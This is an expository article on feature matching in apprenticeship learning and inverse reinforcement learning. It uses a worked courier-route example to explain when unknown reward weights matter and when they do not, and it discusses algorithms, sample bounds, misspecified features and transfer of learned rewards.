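# Feature matching in apprenticeship learning: when unknown reward weights do no harm, and when they do

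## Linear rewards, feature expectations and what demonstrations leave undetermined

Apprenticeship learning is the part of machine learning in which a system learns to act by watching a demonstrator, a person or another system that already does the task well. It suits tasks that people can perform but struggle to score. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving as an example. A driver has to balance keeping a safe distance, staying off the curb, avoiding pedestrians, holding a reasonable speed, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could drive, but they did not believe they could write down how much each consideration counts.

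Abbeel and Ng's approach assumes that such numbers exist anyway. The demonstrator pursues a reward that is a weighted sum of known considerations, and the learner, or apprentice, sees only the demonstrator's behavior, not the weights. (Papers usually call the demonstrator the "expert", though Abbeel and Ng do not require the expert to be optimal.) Surprisingly, the apprentice can do about as well as the demonstrator, judged by the demonstrator's own reward, even if it has the weights wrong.

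### Rewards as weighted sums

Researchers model the task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward for each state, and transition dynamics. The transition dynamics give the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The demonstration environment, where the demonstrator acted, is this process without the reward. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

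A discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, makes later rewards count for less. It multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. The value of a policy is the expected total of discounted rewards when the system follows it.

The linear assumption is that the reward has the form

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s).

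The feature vector φ(s) lists known numerical properties of state s, such as "has just hit another car", and the weight vector w lists what each is worth. The true weights are w*, and ŵ denotes inferred weights. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the assumption that reward is linear in the features as "not restrictive", since a feature may itself be any nonlinear function of the state. This is mathematically correct, but in practice somebody still has to think of the features. A reward that depends on something the features fail to capture lies outside their linear span, the set of rewards that some choice of weights can produce.

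What the assumption buys is one line of algebra. For a policy π that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on,

value(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ)] = w·E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = w·μ(π).

The weights are constants, so they come out of the expectation. The remaining vector, μ(π), contains the policy's feature expectations, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature under the policy. It depends on the policy and the environment but not on the weights, so two policies with equal feature expectations have equal value whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng built their method on this fact. They also keep each feature between 0 and 1 and let the absolute weights sum to at most 1, only to keep rewards bounded. The same algebra works for features of state-action pairs.

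### A courier with three choices

Route choice is a standard illustration of these ideas. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe a robot that must cross a city quickly after seeing an expert's routes. If it only copies the expert's turns, it has no turn to copy at an intersection the expert never reached, whereas a robot that has learned to prefer fast roads with few stop signs can plan its own route. Transport researchers fit similar models to real trips, with weights on factors such as travel time, cost and turns. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) review that work in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* and warn that "matching observed paths is not the same as recovering preferences".

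To see why in a smaller case, suppose a courier has a parcel for a house behind a garden gate and can stay at the depot, take a short route or take a long one. Four features might matter: whether the parcel arrives, whether the courier passes the gate, how many hours the courier walks, and whether the courier tramples any flowers. The true weights, in that order, are w* = (0.5, 0, −0.2, −0.3), so delivery is good, walking and trampling flowers are bad, and passing the gate has no value in itself. The courier chooses only once, so discounting has no effect.

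| Route | Parcel delivered | Gate passed | Hours walked | Flowers trampled | Value under w* | Value under ŵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Long | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The courier takes the short route. An apprentice that watches might infer the weights in the last column, ŵ = (0, 0.5, −0.2, 0), which reward walking through gates but give no weight to delivering parcels or to flowers. Yet these weights give every route exactly its true value, so they also give the same value as w* to every policy that mixes the routes at random. For example, a courier who tosses a coin to choose between the short and long routes earns 0.42 on average under either set of weights.

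### Flat directions

The error ŵ − w* is (−0.5, 0.5, 0, 0.3), which has two parts. The first moves half a point of reward from the parcel to the gate, along the direction (1, −1, 0, 0), and goes undetected because every route that does one does the other. The second removes the penalty on flowers, along (0, 0, 0, 1), and goes undetected because no available route touches a flower. The same problems arise in regression when two variables always move together or when a variable never changes.

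A direction d in weight space is *flat* if moving the weights along it doesn't change the difference in value between any two policies in the environment, that is, if d·(μ(π) − μ(π′)) = 0 for every pair of policies π and π′. The courier's reward has four weights and two independent flat directions, so behavior in this environment can give information about only two quantities: the combined weight on parcel and gate (truly 0.5) and the weight on an hour's walking (truly −0.2).

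Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) generalize this in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. They consider the space spanned by the differences in feature totals between all possible paths in an environment. Changing the weights in a direction perpendicular to that space does not affect how the paths compare. Their theorem says that if a second environment adds a new direction to the span, then some wrong weight vector fits everything anyone could learn in the first environment but fails across the two environments together. This holds even with unlimited, error-free feedback of every type they consider, so they call such ambiguity "structural rather than data-driven". In the courier example, watching for a thousand more mornings would not separate the reward for the parcel from the reward for the gate.

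Far more of this is possible when no features limit the rewards. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers rewards that may take a separate value for every combination of state, action and next state. It shows that the rewards giving every policy the same value form a space of at least |S||A|(|S|−1) + |S| − 1 dimensions, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With ten states and four actions, a reward is a list of 400 numbers, and this space has at least 369 dimensions. Of these, 360 come from moving reward among the possible next states while keeping its average the same. The other nine come from potential shaping, which assigns each state a number, its potential, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward at every step. Along any path these additions cancel, except for a term fixed by the starting state.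 The swap of parcel for gate works the same way on the courier's routes, adding 0.5 to the reward at the gate and subtracting it on delivery.

### Slack directions

Other errors in the weights change the routes' values, but not enough to change the courier's choice. Suppose the courier minds walking less, with a weight of −0.05 instead of −0.2. The short route is now worth 0.49 and the long route 0.47. The gap has shrunk from 0.08 to 0.02, but the courier still takes the short route. Directions like this one are *slack*, meaning that the weights can move some distance along them before the demonstrated behavior stops being optimal.

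For the courier, it is easy to calculate how much the choice of the short route leaves undetermined. Write c for the combined weight on parcel and gate and h for the weight on an hour of walking. The short route is at least as good as the long one when c + 0.2h ≥ c + 0.6h, which means h ≤ 0. It is at least as good as staying when c + 0.2h ≥ 0. An observer who assumes that the courier chose well can therefore conclude that walking has no positive reward, and that the penalty for an hour of it is at most five times the reward for a completed delivery. The true ratio is 0.4, so this bound is very loose.

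Each inequality confines the weights to a half-space, one side of a plane through the origin. The weights that fit all the observed choices form the wedge where these half-spaces overlap. Brown and Niekum write the constraint as w·(μ(s,a) − μ(s,b)) ≥ 0, where a is the action demonstrated in state s, b is any alternative, and each μ counts the features from taking that action and then following the demonstrator's policy. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) turns demonstrations into constraints in the same way, for robots that teach people. A single demonstration by a robot vacuum might constrain how much farther it is worth travelling to avoid the furniture.

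The wedge always includes its tip, w = 0, where every policy is optimal because every policy has value zero. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, use the term degeneracy for the general problem that a large set of rewards makes the observed policy optimal. The wedge is also unbounded, since doubling all the weights doubles all the values and doesn't change which policies are optimal. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fix the length of the weight vector at 1, which excludes w = 0 and sets the scale.

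Their example, similar to the courier, is a delivery robot that dislikes mud three times as much as taking a step. When it makes a two-step detour around some mud, an observer can conclude that mud is at least as bad as two extra steps, but it could still be as bad as twenty. A second demonstration, in which the robot goes through mud when the way around would take four extra steps, shows that mud is at most as bad as four. So slack, unlike flatness, can shrink with more evidence, and some evidence shrinks it faster. In Brown and Niekum's six-cell grid of white and grey squares, one demonstration leaves open the possibility that both colors are equally bad, while a demonstration from another starting square gives every constraint that the full policy would.

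Larian and colleagues prove that a complete set of comparisons between paths, including bad ones, narrows the possible weights strictly more than demonstrations of optimal behavior can. For example, if the courier says that the long route is better than staying at the depot, then c + 0.6h ≥ 0, and the maximum penalty for an hour's walk falls from the value of five deliveries to that of about 1.7. However, no ranking of the three routes gives any information about the weight on flowers.

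How much slack there is also depends on how the demonstrator chooses. Many models assume a soft-optimal demonstrator, who picks better options more often but not always, with a temperature that sets the amount of randomness. In the simplest version the probability of a route is proportional to exp(value/temperature). At a temperature of 0.1 the courier would go short on about 69% of mornings and long on about 31%, and would stay in on fewer than 1%. An observer who knows the temperature can then work backwards from the frequencies to the gap of 0.08 between short and long, and likewise to the gap between short and staying. The slack is gone. (If the temperature is unknown too, the overall scale of the weights stays open, because, as Tran and colleagues point out, larger rewards with proportionally more noise produce the same behavior.)

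The flat directions remain even then. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that, for a soft-optimal demonstrator with known dynamics and temperature, behavior alone identifies the reward only up to a state-dependent potential. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to much more general state and action spaces and adds that behavior also leaves the reward undetermined in places the demonstrator has zero probability of reaching, as with the courier's flowers.

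*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) offers an older division of the ambiguity. It separates "representational" ambiguity, which no experiment can remove, from "experimental" ambiguity, which observation in further environments can. Rescaling the reward, or adding the same constant to it in every state, is representational because neither changes which behaviour is best in the paper's endless, discounted setting. Where a task can end early or late, adding a constant can matter, since a bonus for every step gives the agent a reason to delay. The flower weight and the exact walking weight are both experimental ambiguities under this scheme. That grouping is useful to someone who can choose the environments, but it hides a difference that matters to someone who can't, because more evidence from the same garden may narrow the range of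 possible walking weights but will never narrow the range of possible flower weights.

Not every such gap needs closing. Gleave and Toyer (2022) observe in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that some differences between candidate rewards never change the best policy, while many others do, though perhaps only in states the demonstrator never visited. On the courier's three routes, weights that reward gates but not parcels work as well as the true ones. But an apprentice may want to use the weights in a garden with a different layout, to evaluate a path through the flowerbed, or to search for something better than the courier's route. For which of these uses does not knowing the true weights do harm?

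## The first view: match the demonstrator's features and the weights need not be known

Not knowing the reward weights does no harm if the apprentice does the same job as the demonstrator in the same environment. Abbeel and Ng argued for this view from the fact that policies with equal feature expectations have equal value under any weights.

However, an apprentice will rarely match the demonstrator's feature expectations exactly from a limited number of demonstrations, so the argument must also hold when the match is approximate.

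### One policy for all weights

Suppose the apprentice finds a policy π whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, so that ‖μ(π) − μE‖₂ ≤ ε. (The bars with a subscript 2 stand for ordinary straight-line length.) Then for every weight vector w of length at most 1,

|w·μ(π) − w·μE| ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖μ(π) − μE‖₂ ≤ ε.

The left side is the gap between the apprentice's value and the demonstrator's if w is the true weight vector. The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the size of the dot product of two vectors to the product of their lengths. The second step holds because w has length at most 1 and the features match to within ε. The true weight vector meets this length condition because Abbeel and Ng assume that the absolute values of its entries sum to at most 1, and a vector's length never exceeds that sum.

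The order of the quantifiers matters. The claim is that one policy does well under all weights. It would be trivial to show that for any given weights some policy does well, since one could simply optimize for them, but this is no use to an apprentice that doesn't know the weights. With feature matching the apprentice can settle on π first. Even if an adversary then chose the weights to make π look as bad as possible, π would fall short by at most ε. Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, write the goal in this form:

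max over π of min over w of [w·μ(π) − w·μE].

If w can be any vector of length at most 1, the worst case for a policy π is minus the distance between μ(π) and μE. So the policy with the best worst case is the one whose μ(π) is closest to μE.

The demonstrator need not be optimal, or even competent, and if it performs badly, the apprentice will perform equally badly. The bound covers every w of length at most 1, so it also covers −w, and a policy that does at least as well as the demonstrator under both must do exactly as well. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a post on Arbital from Paul Christiano's AI control blog, concludes that the apprentice never outperforms the expert and reproduces "every linearly measurable quirk" of the demonstration.

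The argument assumes that a matching policy is available. If the apprentice has the same actions and faces the same dynamics, the demonstrator's own policy is always one. A robot that learns from a person may have no such policy. Arbital gives the example of a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star and the learning system can't. The star then becomes the easiest way to tell the two apart, so the algorithm rewards going after stars, and the system may end up with very few points even if it could have scored as well as the human. The post suggests that the human demonstrate again without collecting stars. The bound still holds in this example, but it guarantees little because the distance stays large. Knowing the weights would help here, even in the demonstrator's own environment, because an apprentice that can't match everything has to choose what to give up.

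### Closing the gap round by round

Abbeel and Ng give two closely related algorithms for finding a matching policy. The simpler one, the projection method, keeps a point μ̄ in the space of feature expectations and repeatedly moves it toward μE.

1. Start with any policy and set μ̄ to its feature expectations.
2. Compute the shortfall, w = μE − μ̄. If its length is at most ε, stop.
3. Treat w as if it were the reward weights, and use reinforcement learning to find an optimal policy for that reward.
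4. Compute the new policy's feature expectations. Draw the line from μ̄ to them, move μ̄ to the point on that line nearest to μE, and go back to step 2.

A point partway along the line gives the feature expectations of a mixture of the policies found so far, though usually not those of any single one. To follow a mixture, the apprentice draws one policy at random at the start of a run and follows it to the end. Because expectations are linear, drawing one policy with probability 30% and another with probability 70% mixes their feature expectations in the same proportions.

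The courier example from the previous section illustrates the method. Suppose the demonstrator tosses a coin each morning to choose between the short and long routes, unlike the sensible courier, who always takes the short one. This demonstrator's feature expectations for parcel, gate, hours and flowers are (1, 1, 0.4, 0), and the value is 0.42. The apprentice's initial guess is to stay at the depot.

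| Round | Weights used as the reward | Best route under them | Mixture: stay / short / long | Distance left | Value under w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 100% / 0% / 0% | 1.470 | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 1, 0.4, 0) | Long | 5.1% / 0% / 94.9% | 0.184 | 0.361 |
| 2 | (0.05, 0.05, −0.17, 0) | Short | 2.7% / 47.8% / 49.5% | 0.038 | 0.408 |
| 3 | (0.03, 0.03, 0.01, 0) | Long | 2.5% / 44.7% / 52.8% | 0.036 | 0.406 |

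After two rounds the apprentice earns 0.408, which is 0.012 less than the demonstrator and well within the bound of 0.038 on the shortfall. Round 3 brings the apprentice's features slightly closer to the demonstrator's but slightly lowers its value. This can happen because the method reduces the distance between the features, and with it the worst-case loss over all weights, but not necessarily the loss under particular weights.

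The weights in the table are very different from the true ones. In rounds 1 and 3 they reward walking. In round 2 they punish it so heavily that the long route is worth no more than staying at the depot, though its true value is 0.38. This is because each w is only the current shortfall. It steers the next round toward whatever the mixture lacks, and a weight's sign can flip as soon as the mixture has too much of that feature. With a perfect match, the shortfall is zero and so are the weights, so every policy is optimal under them. Abbeel and Ng call step 2 of their algorithm an inverse reinforcement learning step, but state that their theory "makes no guarantee about any set of weights w found". Arbital instead calls the learned reward a classifier, since it is used to distinguish the demonstrator from the apprentice's earlier attempts.

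Abbeel and Ng's other algorithm, the max-margin method, chooses the weights w under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. A support vector machine makes the same calculation to separate two sets of points. When no weights give a margin above ε, the algorithm stops and returns the whole set of policies. At that stage, the guarantee is that for any weights, some policy in the set comes within ε of the demonstrator, which is weaker than guaranteeing that a single policy does so for all weights.

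There are two ways to get a single policy from the set. The designer can pick one after examining at most k + 1 candidates, where k is the number of features. Or the apprentice can solve a small optimization problem to find the mixture of policies closest to μE. This mixture always lies within ε of μE. Otherwise, the demonstrator would be ahead of every policy in the set by more than ε in some direction w, and the algorithm would not have stopped. Mixing therefore turns a different good policy for each w into one good policy for all of them. In the courier example, the mixture after round 2 is half short and half long, which matches μE exactly.

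Zahavy and colleagues show that the projection method is an instance of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a standard way of minimizing a smooth function over a region with many corners. Here the corners are the feature expectations of deterministic policies. Their version tracks the mixture's proportions as it goes, as the table does, so it needs no separate mixing step at the end. Progress is slow in round 3 because the mixture still contains a little of the bad initial policy, which Frank–Wolfe can only dilute by adding other policies. Zahavy and colleagues add "away steps", which take probability off a bad policy directly. In their tests on a 5-by-5 grid and a driving simulator, the version with away steps closed the gap to the demonstrator's feature expectations faster.

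### How many rounds and how many demonstrations

Abbeel and Ng's first theorem concerns computation. Both algorithms stop, with a distance of at most ε, after a number of rounds that grows no faster than

k / ((1 − γ)² ε²) · log(k / ((1 − γ)ε)).

Suppose there are k = 10 features, the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the error ε is 1. Rewards are at most 1, so a policy is worth at most 1/(1 − γ) = 10, and this error is a tenth of that maximum. The proof guarantees that each round shrinks the distance by about 0.05%. At that pace the apprentice could need about 6,900 rounds, each of which requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem.

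Zahavy and colleagues remove the logarithm from this formula. They also prove that, with away steps, the number of rounds grows only with log(1/ε), so each additional digit of accuracy takes about as many rounds as the last. This rate is much better in principle, but the constant in front depends on the geometry of the problem and contains a factor of 8k/(1 − γ)², which is 8,000 in this example, so the theorem alone doesn't guarantee fast convergence at moderate accuracy.

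The second theorem concerns data. The apprentice has to estimate μE from m demonstrated trajectories, and Abbeel and Ng prove that

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

is enough for the apprentice to come within ε of the demonstrator with probability at least 1 − δ, for any true weights that satisfy their assumption. The proof limits how far the average of m bounded numbers can stray from its expectation, applies this to all k features at once, and sets aside half of ε for the sampling error. With the same numbers as before and δ = 0.05, the first factor is 2,000 and the logarithm is about 6, so the apprentice needs about 12,000 trajectories. Halving the error would take four times as many.

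That figure depends partly on how the proof measures distance. If the apprentice controls the largest error in any single feature instead of the straight-line distance, the factor of k disappears, and the same reasoning gives about 1,200 trajectories. This works because the absolute values of the true weights sum to at most 1, so the resulting error in value can't exceed the largest error in any single feature.

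### The gridworld and the highway

In practice the algorithm needed far less. Abbeel and Ng tested it on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square blocks, with one feature per block indicating whether the agent was in it. Each block had a 10% chance of having a positive reward. The agent could try to move in four directions, but 30% of its attempts failed. The demonstrator followed the optimal policy.

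With γ = 0.99 and an error that is again a tenth of the largest possible value, the theorem requires about 100,000 trajectories, but Abbeel and Ng report that "only a few" were enough to approach the demonstrator's performance. An apprentice that copied the demonstrator's action wherever it had seen one, and moved at random elsewhere, needed far more. Two others, which learned a single rule for each block, never reached the demonstrator's performance because their policies were too crude. The feature-matching apprentice did better still when it was given in advance the list of blocks that carried rewards.

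The theorem covers the worst case over features, demonstrators and weights, so a large gap between theory and experiment is not surprising. The experiment was also lenient, because the reported performance was that of the best policy in the set the algorithm returned, as judged by the true reward. A real apprentice could not pick that policy without knowing the weights. The mixture can be used without knowing them, but would presumably do somewhat worse.

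The driving study tested imitation in a simulator, where a car travels along a three-lane highway at 25 metres per second, faster than all other traffic, and can change lanes or leave the road on either side. One of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them deliberately bad. The 15 features recorded the car's lane and its distance to the nearest car in that lane. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds per style, and the researchers then picked a policy by inspection.

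| Style | Collisions: demonstrated / learned | Right lane: demonstrated / learned | Learned weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice (avoid cars, prefer right) | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.598 / 0.604 | −0.077 |
| Nasty (hit as many cars as possible) | 0.117 / 0.133 | 0.470 / 0.576 | 0.234 |
| Right lane, swerve off-road to avoid cars | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.706 / 0.745 | −0.106 |
| Off-road, swerve into right lane to hit cars | 0.060 / 0.057 | 0.291 / 0.267 | 0.108 |
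| Middle lane, ignore all cars | 0.060 / 0.054 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.009 |

The figures for collisions and lanes are roughly shares of driving time. In every style, the learned policy recognizably reproduced the demonstrated one. The weights mostly make sense, since the weight on collisions is negative for the nice driver and positive for the nasty one. But some features matched only loosely. For example, the nasty demonstrator spent 47% of the time in the middle lane, while the apprentice spent 32%. If that driver had cared only about being in the middle lane, the apprentice would have earned almost a third less reward than the demonstrator.

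Whether this matters depends on the true reward, but Abbeel and Ng never wrote down a reward for any of the styles, so they could not measure how much value the apprentice lost. The study is evidence that matching a handful of features can reproduce a driving style from very little data. It is weaker evidence that an apprentice can manage without knowing the demonstrator's preferences, because a person who knew them chose the final policy.

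### When the features leave something out

The guarantee covers only rewards that the features can express. Suppose the true reward is w*·φ(s) + e(s), where the residual e(s) is whatever the features miss, and suppose it is never larger than η in either direction. Over a whole run, residuals can add at most η/(1 − γ) to the demonstrator's value and take at most the same amount from the apprentice's. The total gap is therefore at most

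ε + 2η/(1 − γ).

The gap can be this large if the demonstrator spends every step in states with a residual of +η and the apprentice spends every step in states with −η, while their features look the same. With η = 0.02 and γ = 0.99, the second term is 4, while the features alone can yield at most 100. Abbeel and Ng give the extra loss as O(‖e‖∞), or proportional to the largest residual, and call this "graceful degradation". That description is fair as long as the residual is small everywhere, since the extra loss is then at most a fraction 2η of the largest possible total.

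The bound is less reassuring when the missing consideration is rare but serious. If the features omit a kind of accident that lowers the reward by 1, then η = 1 and the bound becomes 200 on the same scale, which is too large to rule anything out. The apprentice may still do well, but matching gives it no reason to avoid the accident. Similarly, if the designer in the courier example forgets to record walking time, the short and long routes have identical features. An apprentice that takes the long route every morning then matches the sensible courier perfectly but loses 0.08 each time.

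Neu and Szepesvári (2007), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, tested the effect of bad features. On a 10-by-10 grid with five features, they added random noise of up to half of each feature's maximum. The average error of the max-margin method rose from 0.047 to 0.247. The error of their own method, which adjusts the reward until its near-optimal policy reproduces the demonstrator's actions, rose only from 0.005 to 0.016. However, they measured error as the difference between the learned and demonstrated action probabilities, which favors a method designed to reproduce actions. Abbeel and Ng did not claim that the max-margin method would do this, since two policies can choose different actions and still collect the same features. The comparison therefore probably overstates how much reward the max-margin method lost, though the error measure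 alone is unlikely to explain a fivefold increase.

### Units matter when the match is approximate

Neu and Szepesvári also object that the guarantee depends on the scale of the features. Rescaling the features preserves an exact match, but it can change how close an approximate match is.

Suppose the designer records the courier's walking time in days instead of hours. The short route now takes 0.008 days and the long route 0.025, so they differ by only 0.017. An apprentice with a tolerance of ε = 0.02 can take the long route every morning and still count as matching a courier who always takes the short one. The apprentice loses 0.08 in reward, four times ε. The inequality still holds, but the true weight vector no longer has length at most 1, as the inequality assumes. A day's walking reduces the reward by 4.8, so the vector is now about 4.8 long, and 4.8 × 0.017 gives the loss of 0.08.

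Neu and Szepesvári's own example has two features with equal weights. The apprentice matches the demonstrator on one of them, of which the demonstrator collects an amount μ₂, and falls short by ε on the other, of which the demonstrator collects none. If the true reward scales the features by λ₂ and λ₁ respectively, the ratio of the apprentice's value to the demonstrator's is

1 − (λ₁/λ₂)(ε/μ₂),

which falls without limit as λ₁/λ₂ grows. Limiting the length of the weight vector to 1, as Zahavy and colleagues do, doesn't help, because that rescales the whole reward by one constant, and here each feature has its own.

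Neu and Szepesvári ran experiments in which they replaced the features with random linear combinations of themselves, so that the true reward was still expressible, and reported that the max-margin method performed much worse. The effect is less clear in their table, where the average error rose from 0.047 to 0.070 but the standard deviation with the original features was already 0.148.

The apprentice doesn't need to know the weights, but unless it can match the demonstrator's features perfectly, it does need a rough idea of how large each weight could be. A designer who can put an upper limit on each weight can multiply each feature by its limit before matching, so that errors count more on features where they could reduce the reward more.

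### Equal averages, unequal risk

Feature matching compares averages. Suppose a new path opens in the courier's garden, which takes exactly 0.4 hours, passes the gate and avoids the flowers. Its features are (1, 1, 0.4, 0), the same as the average for the courier who tosses a coin, so an apprentice that always takes the new path matches that courier perfectly. Both earn 0.42 on average, but the apprentice earns 0.42 every morning, while the courier earns 0.46 on half of them and 0.38 on the rest. If a customer needs the parcel within half an hour, the apprentice will always be on time, while the courier will be late half the time. If a steady demonstrator trained a coin-tossing apprentice instead, the apprentice would be late half the time despite matching the demonstrator's features.

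Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, argue that this is a serious omission in areas such as finance and driving, where people's attitude to risk is part of what they demonstrate. They propose that the apprentice match the whole distribution of the total reward, or return. They measure closeness by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average shift in outcomes that turns one distribution into the other. The distance between the coin-tosser and the steady path is 0.04. If the distance is at most ε, then the average returns differ by at most ε, and the averages over the worst fraction α of outcomes differ by at most ε/α.

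This stricter goal is harder to reach. An apprentice that only has to match averages can choose its actions from the current state alone. Zahavy and colleagues cite a theorem that any mixture of policies can be converted into a single policy of this kind with the same feature expectations. However, the conversion can change the risk. If a run lasts two mornings, an apprentice that tosses a coin once and sticks to the result walks either 0.4 or 1.2 hours in total. One that tosses a coin each morning also walks 0.8 hours on average, but on half of its runs it walks exactly 0.8. Lazzati and Metelli construct a three-step task in which every policy without memory is at least 0.5 away from the demonstrator's distribution of returns. They solve this by letting the action depend on the reward collected so far as well as on the current state.

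The choice of distance also matters. Lazzati and Metelli show that under total variation, a stricter measure, the number of demonstrations needed can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the apprentice knows the reward and the dynamics. In one case with eleven states and seven steps, nearly a million demonstrations still leave an expected error of at least 0.18.

Most of their results assume that the apprentice knows the demonstrator's reward, which loses the main advantage of feature matching. They extend one algorithm to unknown rewards, but it relies on an oracle, a subroutine that they assume can solve a hard optimization problem. In many cases a simpler remedy is to add a feature. If lateness matters, the designer can record whether each delivery took more than half an hour, and then the coin-tosser and the steady path no longer match. This works for risks that the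 designer has anticipated and can measure from the state at each step. An aversion to variation in the total is harder to capture, because that variation can't be measured at any single step.

### Other rules for choosing a match

Often many policies match the demonstrator, and the guarantee applies equally to all of them. With the new path open, an apprentice can match the coin-tosser by taking that path every morning, by tossing a coin between short and long, or by any mix of the two. Among the policies that match the demonstrator's feature expectations, maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning selects the one with the highest causal entropy, which measures how random each action is given what the agent knows when it acts. In this example, that policy takes each of the three routes a third of the time and earns 0.42, as do all the other matching policies.

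Gleave and Toyer derive the method by maximizing entropy subject to the constraint that the features match. The reward weights are the Lagrange multipliers that enforce this constraint. The algorithm alternates between finding the best policy for the current weights, with a bonus for randomness, and shifting the weights toward features that the policy collects too little of. Abbeel and Ng use the same shortfalls, but here the weights accumulate them over all rounds instead of starting afresh each time, so the weights need not fall to zero when the features match.

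That makes the weights look more like an estimate of the reward, but the performance guarantee still depends only on the match. The coin-tosser uses the three routes equally, which gives a weight of zero on walking, as for someone who doesn't mind how far they walk. The true weight is −0.2. This error doesn't reduce the apprentice's performance as long as it stays in the same garden.

Adversarial imitation also matches the demonstrator, but protects against a wider set of rewards. In *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*, Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016) define the apprentice's error as the most it can fall short of the demonstrator under any reward in a given class (they use costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed). If the class consists of linear rewards with weights of length at most 1, this error is exactly ‖μ(π) − μE‖₂, and the problem is the same as Abbeel and Ng's.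 A different class gives a different kind of match. For example, Syed and Schapire's game-theoretic version allows only non-negative weights that sum to 1.

Ho and colleagues also change how the apprentice learns. The projection method solves a complete reinforcement learning problem in every round, which is impractical for large tasks. Their algorithm finds the reward on which the apprentice currently falls furthest short of the demonstrator, improves the policy a little on that reward, and repeats. They used it to train neural networks on control tasks with more than 600 continuous inputs. The algorithm is guaranteed to reach only a local minimum, where small changes to the policy no longer help, so some of the gap may remain. The largest remaining gap over the chosen class of rewards still limits how much the apprentice can lose on any reward in that class.

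At the far end of this scale, the apprentice matches how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state. Lazzati and Metelli describe several methods as forms of this, including the widely used generative adversarial imitation learning. Every combination of state and action is then a separate feature, which leaves no residual, because any reward that depends on states and actions is a weighted sum of these features. But the 128-by-128 grid has 65,536 such combinations in place of 64 blocks, and Abbeel and Ng's formula then requires about 190 million trajectories instead of 100,000. Even that number covers only rewards whose absolute weights sum to at most 1. A short list of well-chosen features lets the apprentice learn from a few demonstrations, but the list may leave something out.

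Gammelli and colleagues repeat the original argument almost unchanged in their textbook. They present the same chain of inequalities for every w of length at most 1 and conclude that a close match is enough even when the learned reward is wrong. But their version of the algorithm leaves out the final mixing and returns the single policy that matches best. For the coin-tossing courier on the original three routes, that policy always takes the short route or always takes the long one. Either way, its features are 0.2 away from the demonstrator's, however small the ε at which the algorithm stopped, so the bound doesn't carry over to the returned policy.

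*Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the argument to a robot that learns partly from written comments on its actions, for example about which block to push next. The paper assumes that comments differ whenever actions differ in some relevant feature. A policy whose actions would receive the same comments as the demonstrator's must then have similar features and so, by Cauchy–Schwarz again, similar value. The weights in this proof describe an action's long-run value instead of its immediate reward. Because those weights change with the policy, the proof requires long-run value to be linear in the features for every policy the robot might learn, a much stronger assumption than Abbeel and Ng needed.

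## The second view: a reward is learned to be reused, so its weights matter

Feature matching produces a policy for one environment, but many researchers want the reward itself so they can use it elsewhere. Ng and Russell gave this reason for inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. In a passage quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, they call the reward, rather than the policy, the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* also lists another use for the reward, finding out what a natural system is optimizing. A biologist who wants to know an animal's goals learns little from a policy that only reproduces its movements.

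### What a policy leaves out

A policy gives an action for each state but not the reason for it. Piot, Geist and Pietquin, in *Learning from Demonstrations*, point out that a learned policy therefore cannot adapt when the dynamics change, whereas someone who knew the true reward could work out a new policy.

Suppose a flood slows the courier's short route to a full hour. An apprentice that copies the courier's choice still takes the short route and earns 0.30, although the long route would earn 0.38. Now suppose there is no flood, but a footbridge opens a new route past the gate that takes 0.05 hours. The copying apprentice ignores the bridge, and so does an apprentice that matches features, because the short route still matches the courier's features perfectly. An apprentice that plans with reward weights takes the bridge and earns 0.49 instead of 0.46. Even the wrong weights from earlier,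 which reward gates instead of parcels, lead to the right choice in both cases.

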